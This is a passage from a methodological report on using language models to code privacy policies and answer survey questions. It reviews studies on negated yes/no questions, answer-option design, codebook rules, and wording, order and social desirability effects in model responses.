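The form also affected how well models matched people. The human judgements, about 30 per scenario, came from an earlier study. The best match came from GPT-4 on the plain yes/no form, where its relative probabilities of "covered" and "not covered" accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought the claim was covered (R² = 0.60). A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama reached 0.52, also on the yes/no form, and no other model exceeded 0.27 on any form.

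GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority human view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% figure is a best case, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off. People answered only one form of the question, so we can't tell whether they would have been more consistent than the models. The study also included no models that think before answering.

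Purushothama and colleagues noticed that models given a negated question often answered the positive version instead. Newer models seem to handle negated questions better, but their yes-or-no answers can still be misleading.

### What "yes" means after a negative question

A yes to "Do you not agree?" can mean "I do agree" or "That's right, I don't," and conventions differ between languages. In Japanese, the word for yes often confirms the negative, while German has *doch* and French has *si* for rejecting it.

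In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) studied how models handle such questions. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, to questions about up to 105 moral stories in six languages. In one condition, the model had to begin its sentence with yes or no. The researchers scored the opening word by a fixed rule, which counted yes as support for the term in the question, and had a separate judge model interpret the whole sentence.

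The opening word and the sentence conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and in 31.3% of replies to negative questions. Stronger judge models reviewed a sample of the conflicts after negative questions and sided with the sentence 93% to 96% of the time. When the tested models could answer in a free sentence, their judgements of the stories hardly differed between negative and plain questions (correlation 0.94).

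The meaning of yes depended on the exact wording and the language. The table shows how often yes went with the positive statement and no with the negative one:

| Type of question | English | Chinese | German | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 99% | 96% | 97% | 80% | 77% | 97% |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 97% | 21% | 58% | | 41% | 91% |
| "Do you not agree with it?" | 22% | 47% | 59% | 42% | 42% | 78% |

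(The English questions are shortened. Japanese had no matching version of the second type.)

A program that counts yes as agreement would therefore misclassify about 78% of the English replies to questions like "Do you not agree with it?", but it would almost always classify replies to "Don't you think it was wrong?" correctly. The pattern also varied by model, so one scoring rule per language would not be enough.

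The study covered moral opinions, not questions about documents, and it didn't include Arabic, the language of most policies in the Saudi audit. But "Does the policy not offer a copy?" has the same ambiguity. The writer can avoid that ambiguity by asking a positive question, even when yes is the bad answer, as in "Does the policy allow the company to share data without consent?"

Sometimes an instrument contains a negative item that the auditor can't change. Huang and colleagues recommend either reading the whole sentence or offering complete statements as options. An auditor could have the model write its finding as a sentence, such as "The policy does not offer a copy", and flag any answer whose yes or no conflicts with that sentence.

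Options written as full statements also worked well in their study, where judgements after negative questions correlated at 0.95 with those after plain questions. But in the insurance study, lettered options often reversed the judgement, perhaps because the models there were older and mostly smaller. Even the newer models slightly preferred the option listed second, so the auditor should present the options in both orders.

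Negation probably causes less trouble in questions that don't call for a yes or no answer. In the data from Watson and colleagues, questions containing a negation had 1.4 times the odds of a worse grade, but lack of specificity was more strongly linked to worse grades.

### Deciding what "other", "partly" and "not stated" mean

If yes and no are the only options, the answers can look more certain than they are. When Huang and colleagues let models reply with a free sentence, 85% of replies took a clear side. The rest took both sides, added conditions or took no position. When the models had to start with yes or no, 99% of the opening words gave a usable answer. Some of the stories in the study were deliberately contested, but a yes-or-no question about a privacy policy that grants half of a right poses a similar problem.

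Adding a vague third option doesn't solve the problem. In the Saudi audit, the coders and GPT-5 answered "other" to the copy question for different kinds of policy. "Partly" is also vague unless the question specifies which part must be present.

A better approach is to name the situations that the writer expects to find. For the copy question, the options could be:

| Option | When to use it |
|---|---|
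| Copy offered | The policy says that users can get a copy of their data, in any format |
| Access or transfer only | The policy lets users access their data or move them to another service, but does not mention a copy |
| Copy refused | The policy says that users cannot get a copy |
| Not stated | The policy mentions none of these |
| Unclear | None of the options above fits; quote the passage |

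These options describe the policy, and the auditor decides whether it passes. Alashwali and Alhuzali counted "other" as declaring the right, so they would count the first two options as a pass. A stricter auditor could use the same answers and count only the first. If "unclear" turns up often, the list is missing a situation.

"Not stated" and "not applicable" also need separate definitions, since the models He and colleagues tested often answered "not applicable" when a trial report didn't mention the requested information. "Not applicable" should cover only cases where the requirement can't apply, such as a question about children's data on a site that collects no personal data.

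The scoring rule for such answers can change the totals. Rhodes and Singer left out replies in which a model declined to engage with a test, so a model can raise its score by declining. Counting all those replies as violations would have lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on OpenAI's specification by 2.9 points and GPT-4o's by 1.3. The difference could be much larger in an audit where many documents contain nothing about an item.

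### Having a model check the draft

Researchers can also use a model to check the questions themselves for faults. In *Survey question evaluation at scale*, Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues (2026) tested this with the QAS-99, a checklist of 27 yes/no decisions about possible problems in a survey question, such as vague wording, double-barreled phrasing and missing answer options. GPT-4 and an expert each appraised 118 draft questions written by master's students, who had already appraised their own questions.

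| | GPT-4 | Students | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems flagged per question | 3.5 | 6.3 | 12.1 |
| Average share of the expert's flags also raised | 22% | 37% | |
| Questions with a flagged problem in the answer options | 28% | 68% | 94% |

GPT-4 was much less likely than the students to catch double-barreled questions and missing answer options, two of the faults that matter most in an audit question. On average, the expert had also raised about three quarters of the problems GPT-4 flagged. A flag from GPT-4 is therefore usually worth checking, but a lack of flags is weak evidence that a question is sound.

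Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, did better in some respects. On a subset of 30 questions, it flagged 6.1 problems per question, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4 and between 7.3 and 11.3 for three experts. It found 62% of the problems that the main expert flagged as potential sources of bias, such as sensitive wording or demands on memory, while GPT-4 found 21%. It also flagged more problems that the expert had not flagged.

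The expert's flags are an imperfect standard, because the three experts agreed on only 72% of decisions and Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the main expert may have flagged too much. They used one prompt, report a single run, and did not test whether the flagged questions produced worse data. GPT-4 took under a minute to appraise each question, and the expert took about 15 minutes.

The QAS-99 is also designed for questions that people answer about themselves. None of its listed problem types covers whether a qualifier must be met for the answer to be yes, or whether a question leaves out an exception in the rule it is based on. A writer who wants help with these points has to ask about them directly. Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better on some decisions after they reworded the checklist to say more explicitly what to look for.

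The writer of an audit item could ask the model to list every condition a document must meet to get a yes. If the list for the copy question includes "the policy promises a readable and clear format", the writer will know before the audit that the model may fail policies that the coders would pass. The model may not apply the conditions it lists, though, so the writer still needs to try the item on real documents.

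## Giving the model the conventions human coders use

Trying an item on real documents usually turns up cases that its wording doesn't settle. The coders in the Saudi audit settled such cases with rules that GPT-5 never received. The obvious remedy is to put such rules in the prompt. Explaining terms has helped human respondents a great deal, but it has helped models less, and less consistently.

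### Interviewers who could explain the questions

Survey interviewers traditionally leave the meaning of a question to the respondent. In 1997, the psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad published an experiment on letting interviewers explain it. *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) combined those results with results from three other ways of conducting the interview.

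Professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned people in a laboratory and asked 12 questions from government surveys about work, housing and purchases. The respondents answered about fictional people, using floor plans, work descriptions and receipts, so the researchers knew the correct answer under the official definitions. Half of the situations were straightforward and half were complicated. One question asked whether Pat had more than one job last week. The answer is plainly no if Pat babysits for one family. It is still no if Pat babysits for several, because the official definition treats the same kind of work for several employers as one job.

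All the interviewers first studied the definitions for about an hour. In the strict interviews, they could not explain anything, even when a respondent asked. In the conversational ones, they could explain a term in their own words whenever they thought the respondent needed it.

In the straightforward situations, respondents almost always answered correctly in both versions. In the complicated ones, accuracy was 27% without explanations and 87% in the conversational interviews. But the conversational interviews took longer, with a median of 11.5 minutes instead of 3.4.

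Explanations helped less when interviewers had to wait for a request. Across the four versions that allowed explanations, respondents asked for one on only 47% of the complicated questions, so they often misread a question without noticing. Explanations also had to be relevant to the respondent's problem. In 46 complicated situations where interviewers gave accurate but irrelevant information, only 33% of respondents' answers were accurate.

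The benefit seems to extend beyond the laboratory. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, interviewed 227 people from a US national sample twice, about a week apart. The first interview was always strict, and the second was either strict or conversational. People in the conversational group changed their answers more often, and their reasons fitted the official definitions better.

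A codebook can't pick out the relevant rule, as an interviewer can on hearing that Pat babysits for several families. The people who write it have to foresee the situation, and the model has to find the rule that applies.

### Models answer without asking

Human coders help researchers foresee difficult cases by asking about them. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) describes coders in pilot rounds asking whether labor strikes count as protests, or how many people must be present. The researchers then have to decide and write the decision down. A model that receives only the word "protest" will return a plausible label for every document without anyone having to make these decisions.

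Established codebooks define "protest" differently. ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes labor strikes. CAMEO, a scheme for coding news events, counts strikes as a kind of protest and implicitly accepts a single protester. Both definitions are reasonable, but they would produce different totals from the same newspapers. A researcher who gives a model only the label doesn't know which definition its answers will match more closely.

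The problem arises partly because the usual prompt asks only for a label. An auditor can add an "unclear" option and ask the model to name the missing rule. But the model may still not flag every case that needs a rule, just as some survey respondents misread questions without noticing.

### Whether a model applies the definition it receives

A supplied definition may also conflict with what a model learned in training. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this". A gaming company might call this toxic because it insults another player, but it doesn't target a protected group, so it isn't hate speech.

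*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested nine older models on five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. Given only the category's name, the models matched the human labels 80.3% of the time on average. Adding the official definition raised this to 82.0%.

Extra instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors that the models made with the name alone, and only 20.8% of those in which the model had stated more than 90% confidence. But when Casanova and colleagues substituted a definition from another collection, narrow definitions led the models to label too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest ones led them to label too many, by 9 to 13 points. A definition can therefore change how many items a model labels without correcting most of its mistakes about which ones to label.

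One substituted definition, written for hate speech in comments on Fox News articles, gave slightly better results than the official ones (82.6% against 82.0%), possibly because the human labels fitted it better than the definition their own project had published. If coders depart from their codebook, a model that follows it will label some comments differently than they do.

The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, even a wrong one. An auditor therefore can't use the confidence scores GPT-5 returned in the Saudi audit to tell whether it was applying the coders' rule.

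A better early check is to ask the model to explain the concept before showing it the codebook. Casanova and colleagues measured how similar each model's explanation was to the official definition. Models with closer explanations tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections. The association is moderate, so this check can help researchers choose which models to try first, but it can't replace a test on coded documents.

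Earlier experiments had found that small models relied heavily on category names. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) swapped the category names in the codebook for political violence in Pakistan that Tai and Li later revised. "Riot", for instance, might appear above the definition of another kind of event. The swap would not have affected a model that followed the definitions, but both models they tested this way did worse.

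They also added an arbitrary exception to a category, saying that it did not apply to documents about elephants, and inserted a sentence about elephants into some documents. The model should have changed its answer only when both the exception and the sentence were present. The models did poorly on this test too. They had 7 to 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's models, but an auditor can easily repeat the test with a current one. If an arbitrary exception changes answers that should stay the same, or changes none, the model is unlikely to apply the real exceptions reliably.

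### What happened when researchers clarified a codebook

Nakamura and colleagues revised one of their codebooks and had people and models code the texts again. The coders had to decide whether advice to US presidents during Cold War crises was mainly about an opponent's politics or about military matters. Agreement among the three human coders had been poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.27, and rose to about 0.64 with the revised codebook. Most of the recent models also agreed better with the people, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse.

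The human coders' improvement may be somewhat inflated, because they had already seen the same 100 texts and one of them had written the new codebook. The models had no memory of the first round, but their agreement with the coders could have risen partly because the coders' answers became more consistent. Nakamura and colleagues report that the clearer codebook also improved coding by crowd workers, who each saw only one version, so familiarity with the texts is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

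It is harder to tell which changes helped. The researchers describe clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But the two versions in their appendix contain nearly the same rules, and the main visible difference is four example passages, two political and two military. One part of the guidance for mixed cases contains only a warning that such texts "may be hard to code", so a coder still has to guess.

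Privacy researchers have tried adding legal criteria to prompts. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse ten privacy policies with two kinds of prompt. The plain prompt stated the task and the output format, as a user without legal knowledge might. The detailed prompt added definitions and, for checks of GDPR compliance, the relevant articles' requirements. The models matched or outperformed older specialised tools on most tasks. Because the detailed prompt added definitions and legal requirements together, comparing it with the plain one can't show which matters more.

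Older work suggests that adding to a prompt may not always help. In 2024, Atreja and colleagues systematically varied prompts on four tasks: toxicity, sentiment, attitudes to rumours and the framing of news. Halterman and Keith report that the results depended heavily on the task and the model. The models have since changed, but an auditor still has to test a prompt on the task it will be used for.

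### Writing the rules down

A team that already has human coders can turn their decisions into instructions as follows:

1. Collect the cases that coders argued over or answered differently before discussion. Comment boxes, meeting notes and questions from new coders are good places to look.
2. For each case, write the rule that settled it, including the answer it leads to. "Missing formats are difficult" is no help, but "If the policy offers a copy and mentions no format, answer yes" is.
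3. Add a borderline example on either side of each rule. The two examples should be as alike as possible apart from the feature that decides the answer.
4. State the governing law and what kind of documents or people the item covers.
5. Give the draft to someone who took no part in the discussions, and see where that person's answers differ from the team's.
6. Freeze the text before the final run, and record the model version and settings with it. If a rule has to change later, run every document again.

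A team with few recorded disputes can use models to help find more. Nakamura and colleagues had subject experts code texts from two of their tasks. The experts agreed 93% of the time on texts where 13 models had mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models had been most divided. Asking one model the same question repeatedly is a less reliable way to find disputed texts. Of the seven models they tested this way, only three gave unstable answers clearly more often on texts that divided people.

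The fourth step is partly meant to catch conventions that every coder takes for granted, since disputes won't reveal them. The Saudi coders treated access and copies as separate because they had Saudi law in mind, but GPT-5's prompt didn't name a law. Similarly, a grading scale for essays by English learners should identify who wrote them and preferably include a sample essay at each level.

The fifth step checks whether the written rules are enough without the team's memory. They weren't for the statements about European summits. If an outsider gets the same cases wrong as the model, the rules probably need more work.

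The sample entry below applies these steps to the question about copies. It adapts a format from Halterman and Keith, who put each category's definition, clarifications, exclusions and examples under separate headings.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the policy tell users that they can request a copy of their personal data in a readable and clear format? |
| Purpose | To find out whether users learn that they can get a copy |
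| Law and documents | Saudi Personal Data Protection Law; privacy policies of online shops. Treat access and a copy as separate rights, even if the policy uses terms from European law. |
| Yes | The policy offers a copy. Answer yes even if it does not mention the format. This rule takes priority over the wording of the question. |
| Other | The policy offers access to the data, or transfer to another service, but no copy. |
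| No | The policy offers none of these. |
| Example of yes | "On request, we will send you the personal data we hold about you." The user receives the data, so this counts as a copy. |
| Example of other | "On request, we will show you the personal data we hold about you." The user can see the data but does not receive a copy. |
| Evidence | Quote the sentence that supports the answer. |

The rules come from the Saudi coders, but the examples are invented and nobody has tested the entry. An auditor who thinks the law requires policies to mention the format would change the purpose and the rule for answering yes. Stating the purpose may also help with a policy that no rule covers, such as one that offers a printed summary of the data.

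### Which steps researchers have tested

The most detailed test of individual parts of a prompt also comes from Nakamura and colleagues. They switched six parts on and off in every combination, which made 64 prompts for each of their 14 tasks, and gave them to seven open models. They then estimated how much each part added to agreement with the human coders. The table combines their estimates with results from the other studies:

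| Addition or change | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for yes, no and borderline cases | Nakamura and colleagues | About 3 percentage points more agreement |
| A short definition | Nakamura and colleagues | Under 1 point more agreement |
| Background on the study and its texts | Nakamura and colleagues | About 0.3 points more agreement |
| The official definition | Casanova and colleagues | Accuracy up from 80.3% to 82.0% |
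| Four randomly chosen examples | Casanova and colleagues | Accuracy up from 80.3% to 81.5% |
| Separate headings for each part of an entry | Halterman and Keith | F1 up by 0.13 to 0.14 for US protests and 0.02 to 0.09 for violence in Pakistan; little change for party manifestos |

Explicit rules helped most in the 64-prompt experiment, but their effect was small. Most of the rules were only about ten words long, and the researchers had drafted them from published articles. A rule that settles a frequent dispute could help much more. On the Saudi copy question, the rule about missing formats alone is relevant to nearly half of the disagreements.

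Naming the governing law may still help, even though background information had little effect in that experiment. The background was a summary of a study and its data, which seldom determines how to label a text. A statement that access and a copy are separate rights does determine some answers. Aryal and colleagues' detailed prompts included legal requirements, but only together with other additions.

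The remaining steps are advice. None of these studies added a trained team's unwritten rules to a prompt and measured the change, tested paired borderline examples against ordinary ones, or measured the benefit of freezing the text. Freezing it is still sensible, because documents coded before and after a change would be coded under different rules.

Training a model on documents that people have coded is a tested alternative. Halterman and Keith trained Mistral 7B on about 21,000 coded descriptions of violence in Pakistan, which raised its F1 from 0.53 to 0.82. A model trained this way can learn conventions that nobody has written down, but also the coders' mistakes. An audit of 91 policies has far too few documents for this approach.

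### What can go wrong

Every added rule makes the codebook longer, and weaker models may apply a long codebook less well, as the two small models did with the revised Cold War codebook. All four models in the 2024 codebook experiments also changed some labels when Halterman and Keith listed the same categories in a different order, so the order belongs in the frozen text.

Stronger models seem to handle long codebooks better. Nakamura and colleagues gave the 12-category codebook on Pakistan to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their agreement with the original labels was 0.64 and 0.67, respectively, while the three human coders, working from the same text, averaged 0.46. An auditor using a current model therefore needn't avoid a codebook of about 1,600 words, but should still remove rules that never determine a label.

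Splitting a codebook into a separate prompt for each category can remove context the model needs. Halterman and Keith asked about one category at a time and found no gain in accuracy. They point out that a model given only the definition of assassination may apply it to a drone strike, because the prompt doesn't show that drone strikes have their own category. An auditor who shortens a prompt should keep neighbouring answer options together.

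Examples can mislead if a model copies their surface features. No study here tests this directly, but Mistral 7B made a related mistake when it labeled an event a rally because the text contained the word "rally", although the event met the codebook's definition of a demonstration. A model could likewise learn from the sample entry that "send" means yes and "show" means other. Stating the reason next to each example and adding examples with different vocabulary should both reduce this risk. More examples are not always better. When Casanova and colleagues used software to select examples, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 76.7% to 72.3%.

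Rules can also fit the pilot documents too closely. If a team keeps adding rules until the model matches the team's answers on 50 policies, the final score on those 50 will overstate how well the rules work on other policies. The team should test the frozen codebook on a sample that nobody used to write it, as Tai and Li did with their revised entries. If the codebook fails and the team revises it, the next test needs another new sample.

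Two related results suggest that giving an overly strict model a general instruction to be lenient would replace one bias with another, though none of the studies here tests this in an audit. Broad definitions made models label too many comments as toxic. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh, its average overestimate shrank but its errors grew.

On the Saudi copy question, the coders were lenient about a missing format but strict about the difference between access and a copy. Leniency might lead GPT-5 to accept a missing format too, but it could also lead it to answer yes for more of the policies that offered only access. The model therefore needs one rule for the format and another for access versus a copy.

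## Putting opinion survey questions to models

Whether a politician is honest is a matter of opinion, so a codebook can't settle it the way it can settle how to classify a privacy policy that offers access to data but no copy. When a model simulates a survey respondent, such as a 43-year-old independent who never goes to church, its answers should change with the wording when real people's answers do, in the same direction and by a similar amount.

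People can also ask a model for its own opinion, such as whether the government should spend more on health insurance. If rewording the question changes the answer, the model probably has no settled view to measure.

### Five wording effects in people

Most of the evidence on people comes from split-sample experiments. Researchers divide respondents at random and give each group a different version of a question, so a difference larger than sampling error must come from the wording. The table gives one well-known result for each of five effects:

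| Change | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow" or "forbid" | 62% would not allow public speeches against democracy | 46% would forbid them |
| Agreeing with a statement | 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions | 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals |
| Order of options | Candidates listed first on a ballot gained about 2.5 percentage points on average | The same candidates listed later |
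| Order of questions | Clinton first: 50% called Clinton honest, then 60% called Gore honest | Gore first: 68% called Gore honest, then 57% called Clinton honest |
| Offering "don't know" | Not offered: 15% said it anyway | Offered: 38% chose it |

*Experiments in Wording Questions* (Rugg, 1941) first reported that more people say no to allowing a speech than say yes to forbidding it. The two answers have the same practical effect, but "forbid" sounds harsher. *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1986) traced the difference to people without a strong view, who tend to say no to either question.

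The results on crime and on "don't know" come from Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). The two statements about crime contradict each other, so the shares agreeing should add up to about 100%, but they add up to 117%. Some respondents evidently agree with whatever statement they get, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. The "don't know" question asked whether Russia's leaders were trying to get along with America. Offering "don't know" as an option more than doubled its use, but among people who still gave an opinion, the share agreeing changed only from 59% to 63%.

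The ballot figure comes from *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998). Ohio rotates the order of names between precincts, so its elections work much like a split-sample experiment. When people hear the options instead of reading them, the last one often has the advantage.

The question-order figures are from a 1997 Gallup poll, which *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) uses as an example. Gore led Clinton by 18 points when each was asked about first, but by only 3 when each was asked about second. Respondents apparently adjusted their second answer towards their first.

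### Paired questions for nine models

Tjuatja and colleagues, whose paired survey questions appeared at the start, were the first to compare models broadly with these human effects. They tested five effects, including the four above other than question order. The fifth was the effect of giving a scale an odd or even number of points. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version 50 times. The prompts didn't describe a person to imitate, so the models gave their own answers.

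Each pair of questions received one score. For "allow" and "forbid", the score was the number of "not allow" answers minus the number of "forbid" answers. If a model answered "not allow" 30 times out of 50 and "forbid" 20 times out of 50, the pair scored +10. A positive score meant that the wording shifted the model's answers in the same direction as people's. The researchers averaged the scores over all the pairs for an effect and used a t-test to check whether the average differed from zero.

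The models mostly failed to show the effects seen in people, especially the models trained on human ratings of their answers. Some models' answers did shift in the same direction as people's on some effects. But Tjuatja and colleagues found that typing errors in the questions, which don't change people's answers, also shifted the models' answers. A shift in the human direction is therefore weak evidence of a human-like reaction if typing errors shift the model's answers about as much.

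The models are now several generations old. The test for acquiescence was flawed because it added phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and a yes to a negative question can be ambiguous, as the earlier examples with audit questions showed. It also used only 176 questions.

### Leaning towards yes or no

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided both problems. He gave five models 7,602 questions in English, German and Polish, each in five forms. The neutral form offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. The other forms asked for a yes or no, as in "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" An acquiescent model should accept the first option more often when that means agreeing.

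In English, all five models accepted it less often. Braun concludes that they lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. His published counts for the 3,394 English questions give these percentages:

| Model | Chose the first option in the neutral form | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Sum of the two yes shares |
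|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 98% |

Four of the models leaned towards "yes", as the human respondents did on crime, and GPT-4o had almost no lean either way, so these figures don't support a general lean towards "no". A consistent respondent says yes to exactly one of the two questions about each clause, so the two yes shares should add up to 100%, but for those four models they add up to 120% or more. Braun reached a different conclusion because he compared the "no" answers to the "disagree" question with the second option in the neutral form, although "no" to that question means choosing the first option.

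All five models accepted the first option less often in every yes/no form than in the neutral one. An audit that asks "Is this clause valid?" would therefore pass fewer clauses than one that asks "Is this clause valid or void?" But the questions were about legal texts, so the results are weak evidence about opinion surveys.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides the best comparison with people on opinion questions. It presented moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to 285 people from a representative US sample. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the models tended to answer "no" even when a question was reworded so that "yes" would give the same advice, so rephrasing could reverse their advice.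 People's answers changed much less with the wording. The difference persisted in a second experiment, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third that used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?"

The bias more likely comes from training than from the role the models were given. In a preprint of the work, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, some prompts asked models for advice and others asked them to act as a research participant. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed the bias, but a version without chatbot training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

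Cheung's comment to 404 Media that the yes/no bias is "not something that's shown in humans" holds for these dilemmas, but people can lean towards "no" on other questions. In Rugg's experiment, 62% said no to allowing the speeches and 21% said yes, while 39% said no to forbidding them and 46% said yes. Across the two versions, "no" was about one and a half times as common as "yes". People leaned the other way on the statements about crime. A model that always leaned one way would therefore match people on some questions but not on others.

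A lean towards "no" can also have several sources. The model may prefer the word itself, the place where it appears, or the act of rejecting something. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these in ten recent models, which answered for themselves about 20 moral dilemmas. The method works as follows:

1. Ask whether the model approves of an action, and separately whether it opposes the same action. A consistent model gives opposite answers.
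2. Measure how much more often the model favours the action when "yes" means favouring it than when "no" does. The result runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"), and 0 means no lean.
3. Repeat this with "no" printed before "yes". The average of the two results is the pull of the word, and half the difference between them is the pull of its position.
4. Replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and vary what each label means. Any remaining preference for the affirmative answer can't come from the word "yes".

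Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. In the published breakdown, the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this lean and its position as the second option for 0.21, which implies a score of about −0.49 when "no" came first. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for affirming or rejecting. Turning thinking on reduced the lean from −0.91 to −0.21.

GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem. With reasoning off, it scored −0.08 on the ordinary yes/no questions but +0.42 towards the affirmative answer with neutral labels. A bias towards the word "no" presumably offset this preference in the yes/no version. A researcher who only reversed the question would have judged Luna nearly unbiased.

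The leans were largest on dilemmas where a model favored neither option strongly, and they disappeared where it strongly favored one. Almost any model would therefore look consistent on a test made up of easy moral questions. Huang didn't collect new answers from people, so the experiment shows what changes the models' answers but not whether the same things change people's.

### Changing the order

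Research on question order is at an early stage. Kang wanted to test a regularity in human data, that the share of people who answer two questions differently stays nearly the same when the order of the questions is reversed. Earlier researchers had found this across 72 datasets. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the share who gave different answers about the two men was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other, even though the individual ratings moved by 7 or 8 points.

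Kang put pairs of yes/no questions to a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in both orders, keeping its first answer in the conversation. Instead of asking many people, he recorded the probability the model gave each answer. The model was almost certain of its answers in 17 of 18 pairs when it answered directly, and in 7 of 8 when it answered as a survey respondent. An evenly split group of people can shift by 7 points, but a model that gives one answer a probability near 100% will mostly either keep that answer or switch completely. Changing which label stood for yes also altered some results, so the pilot couldn't show whether the model has human-like order effects.

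Kang cites a test in which Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier ran 334,800 simulated interviews with questions from the World Values Survey. Almost all the models favoured options near the end of the list. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, asked whether opinion questions are more fragile than factual ones. Models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) answered questions from three factual tests and three collections of political or moral statements. For each question and type of change, the researchers calculated the share of versions that received the model's most common answer, so 1 means that the answer never changed:

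| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Opinion answers were less stable in every row, but the gap was small when the wording changed and large when the presentation of the options changed. The option-order scores are surprisingly low. A model that knows a fact should find the right option wherever it appears, but the score of 0.485 suggests that the models often didn't. The same pattern would appear if the scoring compared letters instead of the options they stood for, so that row is worth checking before anyone relies on it.

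Spelling mistakes changed models' answers less in Kamal and colleagues' study than the results of Tjuatja and colleagues might suggest, but the two studies measured different things. Kamal and colleagues set the models to always give their most likely answer. A typing error could lower the probability of that answer from 90% to 60% without affecting their score, but the change would show up in a count over 50 sampled answers. They also didn't compare the models with people, so their score of 0.888 for paraphrases can't show whether models are more or less stable than people.

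### Socially desirable answers

People sometimes give the answer that makes them look good, and simulated respondents seem to do this even more. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested whether rewording could reduce this bias. ("Silicon sampling" means using simulated respondents.) They created 5,441 simulated Americans, as many as in the human data from the 2020 American National Election Studies, and gave each one eight traits, such as age, race and party. Three models answered ten questions as these simulated people, on subjects such as refugees, gun regulation and climate change. On government help with health insurance, for example, the researchers counted "increase" as the socially desirable answer.

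With the original questions, the models chose desirable answers too often. The main remedy used less loaded words and asked what "this respondent" would think. It brought the overall answers of two of the three models closer to people's. Reversing the meaning of the questions had mixed results, and asking the models to be sincere or analytical didn't help consistently.

The improvement depended heavily on which questions were asked. When Chapala and colleagues treated the ten questions as a sample from a larger pool, most of the gains varied too much between questions to be expected on new ones. Rewording the questions in the third person, with no other change, was more dependable. It reduced the excess of desirable answers for both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, but only Llama's answers also came reliably closer to the full spread of human answers.

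Social desirability may not have caused the error. Left-leaning respondents favoured the desirable side of every question that had one, so a political lean could produce much the same error. The human answers are an imperfect standard too, because some of the real respondents may have wanted to look good.

The experiment also changed the wording only for the models and compared every version with people's answers to the original questions. It shows how to bring simulated answers closer to an existing survey. Testing whether neutral wording affects models and people in the same way would require giving both versions to people as well.

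### Simulated respondents in other surveys

The most encouraging evidence for simulated respondents comes from experiments. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 simulated 70 preregistered experiments, and its predicted effects correlated at 0.91 with the real ones. But a correlation can be perfect even if every predicted effect is twice the true size. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) repeated a survey experiment on how accurate people think statements are. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but not consistently their size.

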